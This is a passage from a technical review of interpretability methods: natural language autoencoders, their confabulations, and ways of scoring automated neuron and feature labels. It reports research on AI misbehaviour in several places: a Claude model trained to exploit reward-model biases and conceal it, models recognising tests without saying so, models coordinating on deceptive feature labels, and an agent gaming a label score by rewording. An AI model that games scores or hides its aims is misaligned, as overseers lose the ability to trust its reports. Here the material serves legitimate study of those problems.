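FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always predicting h̄ gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.7. The NLAs in Anthropic's paper reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

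The loss doesn't compare the explanation with the input text, check that it is true, or even require it to be in English. A verbaliser that starts as a plain copy of the target writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" there. Opus saw the passage but not the activation. They then trained both parts of the NLA on its answers, which typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

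Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The verbaliser therefore starts with a prior copied from another model's guesses, and the remaining training has to correct any errors in those guesses.

### What edits and audits suggest

One way to test an explanation is to edit it and see whether the target model's behaviour changes. Claude Opus 4.6 tends to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed the old and new explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between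 the two vectors to the model's activation. At a high enough steering strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and roughly half the time it rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead.

The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may only have made that word more likely. In a second test, the user asked Opus for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, odd answers became more common than they did with a random vector. This edit avoids the earlier objection because neither word names a number. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

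Both edits test the reconstructor as much as the verbaliser. A vector pointing from "rabbit" to "mouse" might change the rhyme even if the original explanation was a lucky guess.

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents a conversation as a test without saying so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the explanation for any of them referred to a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned a test. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate.

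That result is open to the text-inversion objection. A chemistry question with four lettered options looks like a test, and a verbaliser that recovered the question could infer that itself. The researchers think this less likely because the verbaliser is given one activation, not the whole conversation. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the rate of flagged transcripts rose or fell accordingly.

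In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from an NLA's explanations of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so the text contained the clues. The experiment doesn't show whether Qwen had already drawn the inference or the verbaliser drew it.

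The most practical evidence comes from an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Anthropic first trained it on fabricated documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, AI agents with an NLA could discover the cause, but agents with a sparse autoencoder could not reliably do so. Some explanations named the fictitious Oxford study that the documents described.

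But the verbaliser in this audit started as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned from the same documents. In the same setup, Li and colleagues' verbalisers reported facts whether or not the target knew them. This weakens the claim that the explanation came from the activation, though an auditor may not mind, because anything the verbaliser learned this way is also somewhere in the target. However, NLAs trained on a later layer of the model often mentioned individual biases but never the reward model, which is hard to explain if the verbaliser was only repeating what it knew.

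### False claims about the text

The same paper reports that NLAs confabulate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model check every claim that could be judged true or false from the text. About 64% of claims about the general theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places or things and 24% of claims about details.

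The false claims were usually related to the subject of the text. For example, the NLA wrongly claimed that a text about Korean historical records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The researchers advise reading the explanations for themes and distrusting the details.

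A claim that is false about the text may still be true about the model's computation. A language model predicts what comes next, so its activations represent things that the text doesn't contain. The explanation of the couplet mentioned a rabbit before one had appeared in the text, so a checker with only the first line would have marked the claim as unsupported. A model reading about Korean records might well represent the title *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the Korean name for the official annals of the Joseon dynasty.

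Conversely, a claim can be true of the text without describing the computation, as when a verbaliser recovers the input and summarises it. Researchers can easily check claims against the text because they have it, but this is only an indirect test of whether an explanation describes the computation. Still, a wrong quotation or an invented surname can rarely be defended as a description of the computation, and readers can't tell from the explanation whether such a detail is an error or a correct report of something the model was about to write.

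### Starting from false statements

If the warm start supplies the verbaliser's prior, changing the warm start should show how much of that prior survives training. Experiments in the summer of 2026 tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, keeping Anthropic's published method and changing only the warm-start text Claude wrote.

In the first, all of Claude's summaries ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbaliser added it to every explanation. Within 100 training steps, about an eighth of the total, the sentence had disappeared. Explanations had a length limit, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space that could be used to help the reconstructor. When Claude expressed a love of Carthage through the wording of its summaries, 9% of explanations still mentioned the city after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

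The third experiment asked Claude for false statements related to the passage. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. The table compares this NLA with one that had a normal start. A claim counts as plausible if it is true of the text.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
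| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training removed the sentence about Carthage because it was useless, but did not remove the false claims. Training also did not make the normal NLA more truthful, since its share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds.

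One of two proposed explanations is that a few true details may account for nearly all of the result. Even when Claude was told to make everything up, it almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the verbaliser learned to do the same. Another NLA, warm-started on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

Another possible explanation, compatible with the first, is that the false claims carry information because they are false in a regular way. A false claim about Portuguese fishing villages, for example, may be a kind of error that Claude makes about textile crafts but not about tax law. The reconstructor could learn what each kind of error indicates. Anthropic's deletion test gives some support to this, because removing a false claim related to the text hurt reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one.

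*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a general version of the second point. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "recipe" for every text about dogs and "dog" for every recipe. A reconstructor that learned to undo the swap would do exactly as well as before, but a human reader would be wrong every time. So even a perfect reconstruction score cannot guarantee that the words mean what a reader thinks they mean.

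Denamganaï then measured how much a reader can learn from real explanations. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several versions with one or two details changed, and a second model, the judge, ranked them. The score is 0% if the evidence helps no more than evidence from a different conversation, and 100% for a perfect ranking. With the full transcript, the judge scored 92% to 100%. With only the NLA's explanation, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. Explanations did much better at the easier task of identifying which conversation an activation came from, so they contain enough to recognise a conversation but too little to check a particular statement about it.

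A private code between verbaliser and reconstructor doesn't seem to be the main reason. For Qwen, a reconstructor from another family of NLAs interpreted the explanations as well as the one trained with the verbaliser. For Gemma, the original reconstructor had some advantage, but it also failed to separate true accounts from false ones.

All the models in these experiments are small. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more accurate claims than the Qwen one with a slightly lower FVE, about 0.61, so the proportions may not carry over to frontier models. But the loss doesn't reward truth in frontier models either.

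### When better reconstruction brings more unsupported claims

Confabulation stayed roughly flat during training in Anthropic's Claude models, even though true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three open models and found that it rose. An index combining the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing faults rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Two quantities that both rise during training can easily be highly correlated, so these figures can't show that one causes the other. They do show that training on reconstruction doesn't fix the problem by itself.

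The explanations also became more useful to a separate model that saw only an explanation and had to distinguish very similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". In one example, the source text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the NLA gave several false names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These names resemble the right one and might help a reconstructor that has learned to expect such near misses.

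Lek and colleagues point to a gap in what the loss can reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and an explanation correctly narrows this to "horizontal". That is useful information. But the reconstructor must produce a single vector, and right and left average to zero, so its best guess is no better than before. For vectors of length 1, the smallest possible error is

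2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. It is 2 with the explanation and 2 without it, so the verbaliser gets no reward for being right.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" is enough to identify the original as right. The reconstructor's error then falls, and the verbaliser is rewarded. Training repeats this at many levels of noise. The table compares Flow-NLA with their reruns of Anthropic's method, in percentages. Classification measures how accurately another model identifies properties of the source text, such as its topic, from the explanation alone.

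| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification, standard | Classification, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

Flow-NLA kept the share of unsupported claims near or below its level after the warm start without losing classification accuracy, but most of its claims still have no support in the text. The new loss rewards only better predictions of the activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording. Technical differences between the training runs also make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new loss.

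Bazzani and Mossing took a more direct approach, using a language model to judge the explanations for the last 50 training steps. It rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised claims that the text contradicted. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss elsewhere except in detecting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and heavily hedged.

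This training improves only the claims that somebody can check. Without it, a reader can treat an NLA's accuracy about the text as a rough sign of its reliability about the model's internal state, but that accuracy is a weaker sign once the NLA has been trained for it.

### Predicting what a model would have done

One way to check a claim about a model's reasons is to see whether it helps predict the model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a large test on this idea in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b, the error appeared once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the error.

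An AI system collected thousands of such cases from real conversations and measured the effect of each edit. A second AI agent then received a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The final sets contained 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma and 1,497 for Qwen3-8B.

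None of the tools helped agents rank an edit that mattered above one that did not. Across the settings tested on Gemma, access to a tool changed the probability of a correct ranking by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every difference was within the margin of error. The result held for agents from three companies, even after considerable effort to improve how the agents used the tools.

The tools did influence the agents. For randomNum, the NLA described the model as generating a number between min and max, which pointed to the cause. But other outputs missed the cause or misled the agent, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but this added nothing new for an agent that had read the transcript. They stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

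The researchers also looked again at four cases in which Anthropic's NLA had produced an explanation for a model's odd behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without the NLA's explanation, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the NLA's cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. A verbaliser with a good sense of how language models go wrong could therefore have produced the same hypotheses without reading the activation. This doesn't show that the NLA was guessing, but it makes the successes weaker evidence than they appear.

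The same tools worked on models with secrets because fine-tuning a model to hide a word leaves that word in its activations, even when nothing in the prompt suggests it. An investigator can then look for a concept that doesn't belong. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually some part of the prompt, and nothing about it stands out.

An accompanying post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, describes the test's limits. Every behaviour in the test has a cause that can be found by editing the prompt, and reading activations has the least to add in such cases. A co-author comments there that the tools should matter most when no such edit is possible, for instance when a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. The post acknowledges that a tool may correctly report a model's state without helping to predict anything.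 It recommends treating causal claims based on these tools only as suggestive evidence.

It remains unclear whether the causes are missing from the activations or only from the explanations. Bazzani and Mossing asked whether NLA explanations reveal that a misleading hint caused a model's wrong answer. None of their improvements to the NLA made much difference, and they suggest that activations may contain little such information. Denamganaï ran a similar test on two other models and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly. The probe detected when the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's explanations of the same activations never mentioned the hint.

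## What label scores catch and miss

A neuron label predicts when its feature will be active, unlike a verbaliser's explanation. The usual tests check these predictions on a sample of passages. They can expose a projected label only if the sample includes passages where the label is wrong, and the standard way of choosing passages yields few of them.

### Why random negatives are an easy test

In detection tests, researchers usually pick the negatives (passages that don't activate the feature) at random. Suppose the explainer gives the label "stop" to the neuron that responds to "stop" only after words like "don't". The numbers below are invented for a scorer that applies this label perfectly.

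| | Scorer answers "active" | Scorer answers "inactive" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 activating passages | 100 | 0 |
| 100 random negatives | 1 | 99 |
| 100 negatives that contain "stop" | 100 | 0 |

With random negatives, the label's balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.99)/2, or 0.995. With negatives that contain "stop", it is (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5, the same as guessing. A label that included the condition would score 1 on both tests, so the test with random negatives barely separates the two labels.

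A label that fits every activating passage and a share p of the negatives has a balanced accuracy of 1 − p/2, so the score depends on how common the named concept is. For a label about prepositions and articles, p is close to 1 and the score is close to 0.5, which probably explains the 0.54 for the grammatical label on the food-and-leftovers feature. Random negatives therefore expose an explainer that falls back on grammar, but not one that falls back on a plausible topic. Few random passages are about European cities, for example, so a label naming them can score close to 1 if the activating passages share that topic.

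### Testing for false positives and false negatives

Jing Huang and colleagues designed a stricter test for GPT-4's labels of GPT-2 XL neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They sampled 300 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. To find false positives, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each label, put each one in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fit the label.

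The labels had an average precision of 0.64, meaning that just over a third of the words that fitted a label did not activate the neuron. For example, one neuron labelled as responding to four-digit years was active on 1959 but not on 2003. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the text that activated a neuron did not fit its label. The recall figure may be too low, because the researchers counted any activation above zero, including ones too weak to matter.

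Simulation scores did not predict these errors. Their correlation with F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, was −0.1. The scores ranged only from 0.8 to 1, and correlations are often weak over such a narrow range, but the scores still would not have helped someone choose among these labels.

Huang and colleagues explain the discrepancy with the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of passages contain "2001", the original test's five random passages have about a 0.5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵) of including at least one that does. Otherwise, the label can get a perfect score even though the neuron doesn't respond to "2001".

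They also tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's answers. In their example, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers give some of its neurons the values they had when the prompt contained 2000, and check whether the answer changes to 2001. They ran tests like this on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, choosing the neurons by their labels and scores. On most tasks, these neurons changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen ones. Only neurons with labels about numbers did better.

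Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had far more effect. The model therefore contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels did not help find them. This failing is separate from the errors above, because a neuron can respond reliably to a concept without influencing the answer.

### Near misses as negatives

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) replaced random negatives with sentences that are similar to the activating ones but do not activate the feature. These refute faulty labels more effectively and expose biases in existing labelling methods, which tend to produce labels that are too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. The more of these sentences fit a label, the further its score falls. In the invented example, all of them fit, and the score fell from 0.995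 to 0.5.

Negatives similar in meaning to the top examples work well for exposing a projected topic. For the feature that responds to capitalised words after a comma, these negatives will often be about European cities too, and some will name a city with no comma before it. The label "European cities" wrongly predicts activity on those. Such negatives are less useful against a label that is too broad about spelling, because words with similar spellings can have unrelated meanings.

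The target model's other features can also supply near misses. EleutherAI tried taking negatives from text that activates a feature with a similar direction. McCann proposes a test that uses pairs of passages. One passage activates the feature but not a similar feature, and the other does the reverse. A judge sees the first feature's label and estimates how likely each passage is to activate that feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the correct passage the higher probability.

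The most common expert label that McCann examined is "plural nouns". It would score about 0.5 on this test whenever both features respond to plural nouns, even if it describes each accurately. In that set of labels, 82% of features share their label with at least one other feature, and knowing a feature's label narrows it down, on average, to the equivalent of about seven candidate features. McCann's proposal would cost roughly 32 times as much as a single detection score, and McCann does not test it on labels written by language models.

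In a more adversarial version, researchers construct the near misses. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examined features that seem to respond to reasoning. They inserted particular tokens into other text to see whether the tokens alone would activate a feature. They also had a language model search for counterexamples, including paraphrases that kept the meaning of a piece of reasoning but changed its wording. No feature met their criteria for genuine reasoning. Researchers were looking for reasoning when they selected such features, so the label came partly from their question.

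### Four measures of mismatch

A single score can't show how a label is wrong. Puri and colleagues designed FADE, a set of four measures, to separate the possibilities.

| Measure | What should happen if the label is right | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Text that the scorer writes from the label activates the feature more than random text does | The label is too imprecise, or wrong |
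| Responsiveness | Real passages that express the concept activate the feature more than passages that don't | The concept does not reliably go with strong activation |
| Purity | The strongest activations all come from passages that express the concept | The feature also responds to other things |
| Faithfulness | Changing the feature's activation makes the target model write more about the concept | The feature does not promote the concept in the output |

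Clarity and responsiveness both depend on how often a passage with the concept has a higher activation than one without it. If that happens in a fraction q of comparisons, the score is |2q − 1|, so 90% gives 0.8 and 50% gives 0.

Faithfulness compares the model's output at the feature's most effective setting with its output when the feature is off. If 20% of the model's continuations express the concept with the feature off and 60% do at the most effective setting, the score is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.5.

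In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" had the label "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the strongly activating passages did contain the word. Clarity was low because a scorer given only the word "belt" writes about clothing, so the error showed up only in text from outside the sample. Another label captured a feature's main concept but had low purity because the feature had other meanings too.

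Simulation scores also miss some of what the four measures capture. Puri and colleagues examined neuron labels from an explainer that other researchers had trained to get high simulation scores. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the average label, and worse purity.

### Writing new text

Having a model write new text from a label may expose labels that pass every test on existing passages, because the new text can go beyond the probe dataset. When EleutherAI asked a model to write ten sentences from each of 300 labels, a significant fraction of the labels produced no sentence that activated the feature. He et al. give two examples from Neuronpedia. One feature's label was about web development instructions, but text written from it produced zero activation. Their own explainer identified the feature's subject as Dart,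 a programming language. The other label was about third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

The second label looks like a projection of familiar grammar. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label is true of every top example, but it leaves out the word itself and the film titles. A scorer that checked only whether the label fits those examples would miss this omission.

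A feature may also fail to activate on text that fits its label because the feature is unreliable, even if the label is accurate. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and measured the feature's sensitivity, which is the share of new passages that activate it. Among 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

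To check that the new passages were good imitations, Tian and colleagues took 62 passages that had failed to activate the feature, mixed them with real examples and unrelated text, and showed them to people. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. One known cause of such failures is that a narrower feature activates in place of a broader one on some text. For example, a feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because a separate algebra feature activates instead. An accurate description of what activates the broader feature will still predict activity on text where the feature is inactive.

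Insensitive features are a minority, so they can't explain most failed labels. The study covers only about a fifth of the features sampled, because the researchers excluded rare ones and those that depend on long contexts. In preliminary tests, adding the automatic label to the examples in the prompt made the generated text less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general and imprecise.

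### An audit of fifty labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked by hand the labels that EleutherAI's software, Delphi, produced for the first 50 features of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B. They judged that 19 of the 50 failed:

| Fault | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input when the feature is mainly about the model's next word | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

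The wrong labels are the most obvious candidates for projection. One described "short substrings" when the feature responded to tokens ending in "u". Only two in 50 were wrong, but an explainer can also fall back on familiar concepts when a feature has no clear input pattern. In an example from EleutherAI, Llama at first listed only function words and punctuation marks for a feature, much as it does for noise. When given evidence that the feature made words like "she" and "her" more likely as the next token, Llama revised its answer. The first description would have been hard to distinguish from a projection, and detection can't test the second properly because it checks descriptions only against the input.

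Parkhamchuk and Payne then had interpretability experts label 27 features using experiments. The experts' labels had an average detection score of 58%, compared with 85% for Delphi's. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5%. The human label, which added "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activated the feature, scored 59%.

If the longer label is correct, a careful scorer should do at least as well with it as with the shorter one. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scorer may have had trouble applying the qualifications. They point out that over 98% of a feature's activations lie below the top range and follow a much noisier pattern, and that the experts tried to cover these too. EleutherAI reports that its labels are 76% accurate on average, but that accuracy can fall below 40% for less active features. But Claude Haiku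 4.5 both wrote the automatic labels and scored all the labels, so it may have applied labels in its own style more accurately.

An AI agent working towards such a score had a tool for testing a feature's effect on the model's output, but rarely used it because the results did not improve the score. On one feature, it reworded the label 45 times to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature any further.

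### When the scorer shares the explainer's assumptions

A label can also score well because the scorer supplies a condition that the label omits. Suppose the explainer again labels the "don't stop" neuron "stop", and the scorer has to write sentences from that label. EleutherAI points out that it might write only sentences containing "don't". This could happen if both models strongly associate the two words. The neuron would be active on every sentence, so the label would score well, but it would mislead someone who used it to search for text about road signs.

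The target model's activations limit this problem in detection and fuzzing. In FADE and Huang and colleagues' test, a language model decides which passages fit the label, so its interpretation of the label helps determine the right answers. Huang and colleagues checked their sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and excluded the incorrect and ambiguous ones.

Kim and colleagues describe using language models to both explain and score as a "self-referential" loop, and cite evidence that models can coordinate to give features deceptive labels. Using a scorer from another model family is a partial remedy. Puri and colleagues compared several models' ratings of passages with those of GPT-4o. A compressed Llama 3.3 70B agreed with GPT-4o 93% of the time when GPT-4o rated a concept clearly present, but only 32% of the time when GPT-4o rated it partly present. For GPT-4o mini, the figures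 were 79% and 45%. Changing the scorer therefore matters most in borderline cases. On detection, EleutherAI found that Llama and Claude gave similar scores, so the results are less likely to reflect a quirk of one model, though they could still reflect an assumption both models share.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested features without an explainer by having people look for the one passage in a set that did not belong with the others, which all activated the same feature. They were right 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 78% when the passages came from the highest activations. This shows that the passages usually have something noticeable in common, but the test does not measure whether a label describes it correctly.

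### Scoring a feature with another feature's label

Researchers can check whether a score depends on the label by giving the scorer another feature's label. In Huang and colleagues' test, these mismatched labels had an F1 of 0.00, compared with 0.56 for the real ones. But when the researchers trained a simple classifier on 16 neurons at once, randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69 and neurons with suitable labels reached 0.73, so most of the score came from the classifier.

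*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows why such a baseline is necessary. In fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, the wrongly marked passages averaged 3.6 marked tokens and the correctly marked ones 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, given how many the wrong passages carried, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. When Chen equalised the number of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, while the Llama scorer's result hardly changed. Llama had apparently not exploited the flaw, but a score of 0.84 on such a test is not in itself evidence for a label.

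Chen also ran simulation tests on passages cut at random positions, which removes a similar clue. With real labels, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.331 for Jev, a commercial model, and 0.194 for Llama 3.1 8B. With shuffled labels, the averages were 0.013 and 0.019. The scorers were therefore using the labels, and the labels were at least somewhat related to their features.

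Shuffling would also expose an explainer that wrote the same stock phrase for every feature, since exchanging identical labels leaves the scores unchanged. But more specific labels can pass this test easily, even when they are incomplete. On the "don't stop" neuron, "stop" would outscore a label about days of the week by almost as much as the complete description would.

### Which projected labels survive

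A test is more likely to catch a projected label the more often that label is wrong about the test's passages. A stock label about function words usually fails an ordinary detection test. A label naming a familiar topic that overlaps with the feature's behaviour can pass that test, but is likely to fail on near misses or new text, as "web development instructions" did.

A projected label passes scoring when its predictions are correct for everything the researchers sampled. Suppose the probe dataset is a list of airports written like "Heathrow, London", in which every European city follows a comma and nothing else does. The labels "European cities" and "capitalised words after a comma" then give the same predictions for the whole list, so no scorer can distinguish them, whichever negatives the researchers choose from it.

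If a feature labeled "European cities" actually depends on commas, a new sentence such as "I love Vienna" or "On Monday, Peter left" can expose the error. But a scorer that has only the label may write another list of cities separated by commas, and the feature will be active on most of it. To write a sentence that exposes the error, someone has to suspect that the comma matters.

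## Controls that separate the feature from the explainer's guess

Several controls depend less on someone already suspecting what is wrong with a label. Researchers can repeat the labelling on different data, test the explainer on functions whose rules they wrote themselves, or let it run experiments on the target model. Each control catches only some projected labels.

### Relabelling from resampled data

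The easiest check is to label the same feature many times and see whether the label stays the same. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. From a probe dataset of 10,000 pictures, they draw 10,000 at random with replacement, so some pictures appear several times and others not at all. They label the neuron using this new dataset, then repeat the process, usually 100 times. Each run counts as one vote for a concept. They then add concepts to a candidate set, from most votes to fewest, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 votes.

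The method comes with a guarantee that the set probably contains the right concept, which rests on counting votes. If the right concept is missing from the set, at most five runs chose it. Even if each run had only a 20% chance of finding the right concept, so few votes would occur about once in 50,000 times. (The paper prints its formula in two forms that exchange the probabilities of success and error, but its proof relies on this argument.)

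The guarantee assumes that the right concept is on the list of possible labels, and that it fits the neuron better than every other concept by some margin Δ. Suppose fit means the share of pictures on which neuron and concept agree. For n pictures and a list of |C| concepts, the paper's formulas then limit the chance that a single run goes wrong to

p = 2|C| × e^(−nΔ²/2)

With 10,000 pictures and the 1,198 concepts in Broden, a margin of 0.05 gives a p of about 0.009. A margin of 0.03 gives a p above 1, which guarantees nothing. Margins are small for rare features. If a neuron is active on 1% of pictures, a perfect label agrees with it on every picture, but a completely wrong label that applies to a different 1% still agrees on 98%. In practice, researchers can't measure the margin without already knowing the right concept.

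Yan and colleagues applied the method to Network Dissection and to CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to words using a model trained on images and captions. The table shows results for three image networks. Each cell gives the average share of votes for the most popular concept, then the average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of the votes.

| Labelling method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
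|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9%, 3.1 | 51.2%, 5.9 | 53.7%, 5.6 |
| Network Dissection | 79.2%, 2.1 | 91.3%, 1.3 | 27.8%, 7.0 |

A single published label often leaves out several close competitors. But stability is not evidence that a label is true, because a method that labelled every neuron "person" would get 100% of the votes and a candidate set of one.

Resampling also can't add images that the dataset lacks. Every resample of Pascal has as few pool tables as the original, so the neuron identified as a pool table detector using ADE20k could keep its wrong Pascal label in all 100 runs. The proof doesn't account for this because it assumes the runs are independent, although they all reuse the same pictures.

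For CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added only about 30% to the running time, because the network has to process each picture just once. With a list of 20,000 words, the 100 runs more than doubled the running time. A language model would have to write a new label for each run. At the price Paulo and colleagues estimated, 100 labels for each of a million features would cost about $20,000, and someone would still have to decide which differently worded labels count as the same vote.

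*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a related check for a whole set of scores. Researchers repeat the evaluation with new random examples and distrust the scores if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if the top-ranked features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. All four scores in that study failed the correlation criterion on both target models.

### Functions with known answers

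Nobody knows the correct label for most features, but researchers can build functions whose rules they do know. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 of these, including numerical formulas, operations on strings of letters, and functions that respond to words associated with a concept. Some functions have exceptions, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. The explainer can't see the code, so it chooses inputs, observes the outputs and writes a description.

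To check a description in words, a separate model reads it and picks which of three examples fits the function, so random guessing would score 0.33. The best explainer, an agent based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of all functions adequately. The table shows success rates on the word functions under three conditions. For the middle column, the explainer received ten words chosen in advance, two of them related to the concept, and could not run its own tests.

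| Explainer | Its own tests only | Ten given words | Given words, then its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The agents did worst when they had to find the concept by themselves. They tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. An explainer's prior can therefore influence which experiments it runs as well as how it interprets them. On functions that map one thing to another, such as gemstones to their colours, GPT-4 scored 0.92 with both given examples and its own tests, compared with 0.74 with the examples alone and 0.78 with the tests alone.

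Some failures look like projection or worse. Llama 2 often made up a function's outputs without running it. In one printed example, GPT-4 described a function that responds to road transport as selective for "ground transportation vehicles", even though it had already tested "train", which scored 0.13 compared with 0.98 for "car".

These models are old, and newer benchmarks set different tasks. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) reverses the usual task by giving an agent a concept and asking it to find the matching sparse autoencoder feature. The agent can submit up to 64 texts it has written at a time and see which features they activate. The benchmark then tests the chosen feature on separate texts that the agent never sees. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) uses six published studies of how language models perform particular tasks, and checks whether an agent reaches the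 same explanations as the human researchers. The human explanations may be wrong, though, and an agent that had read the studies in training could pass by recalling them.

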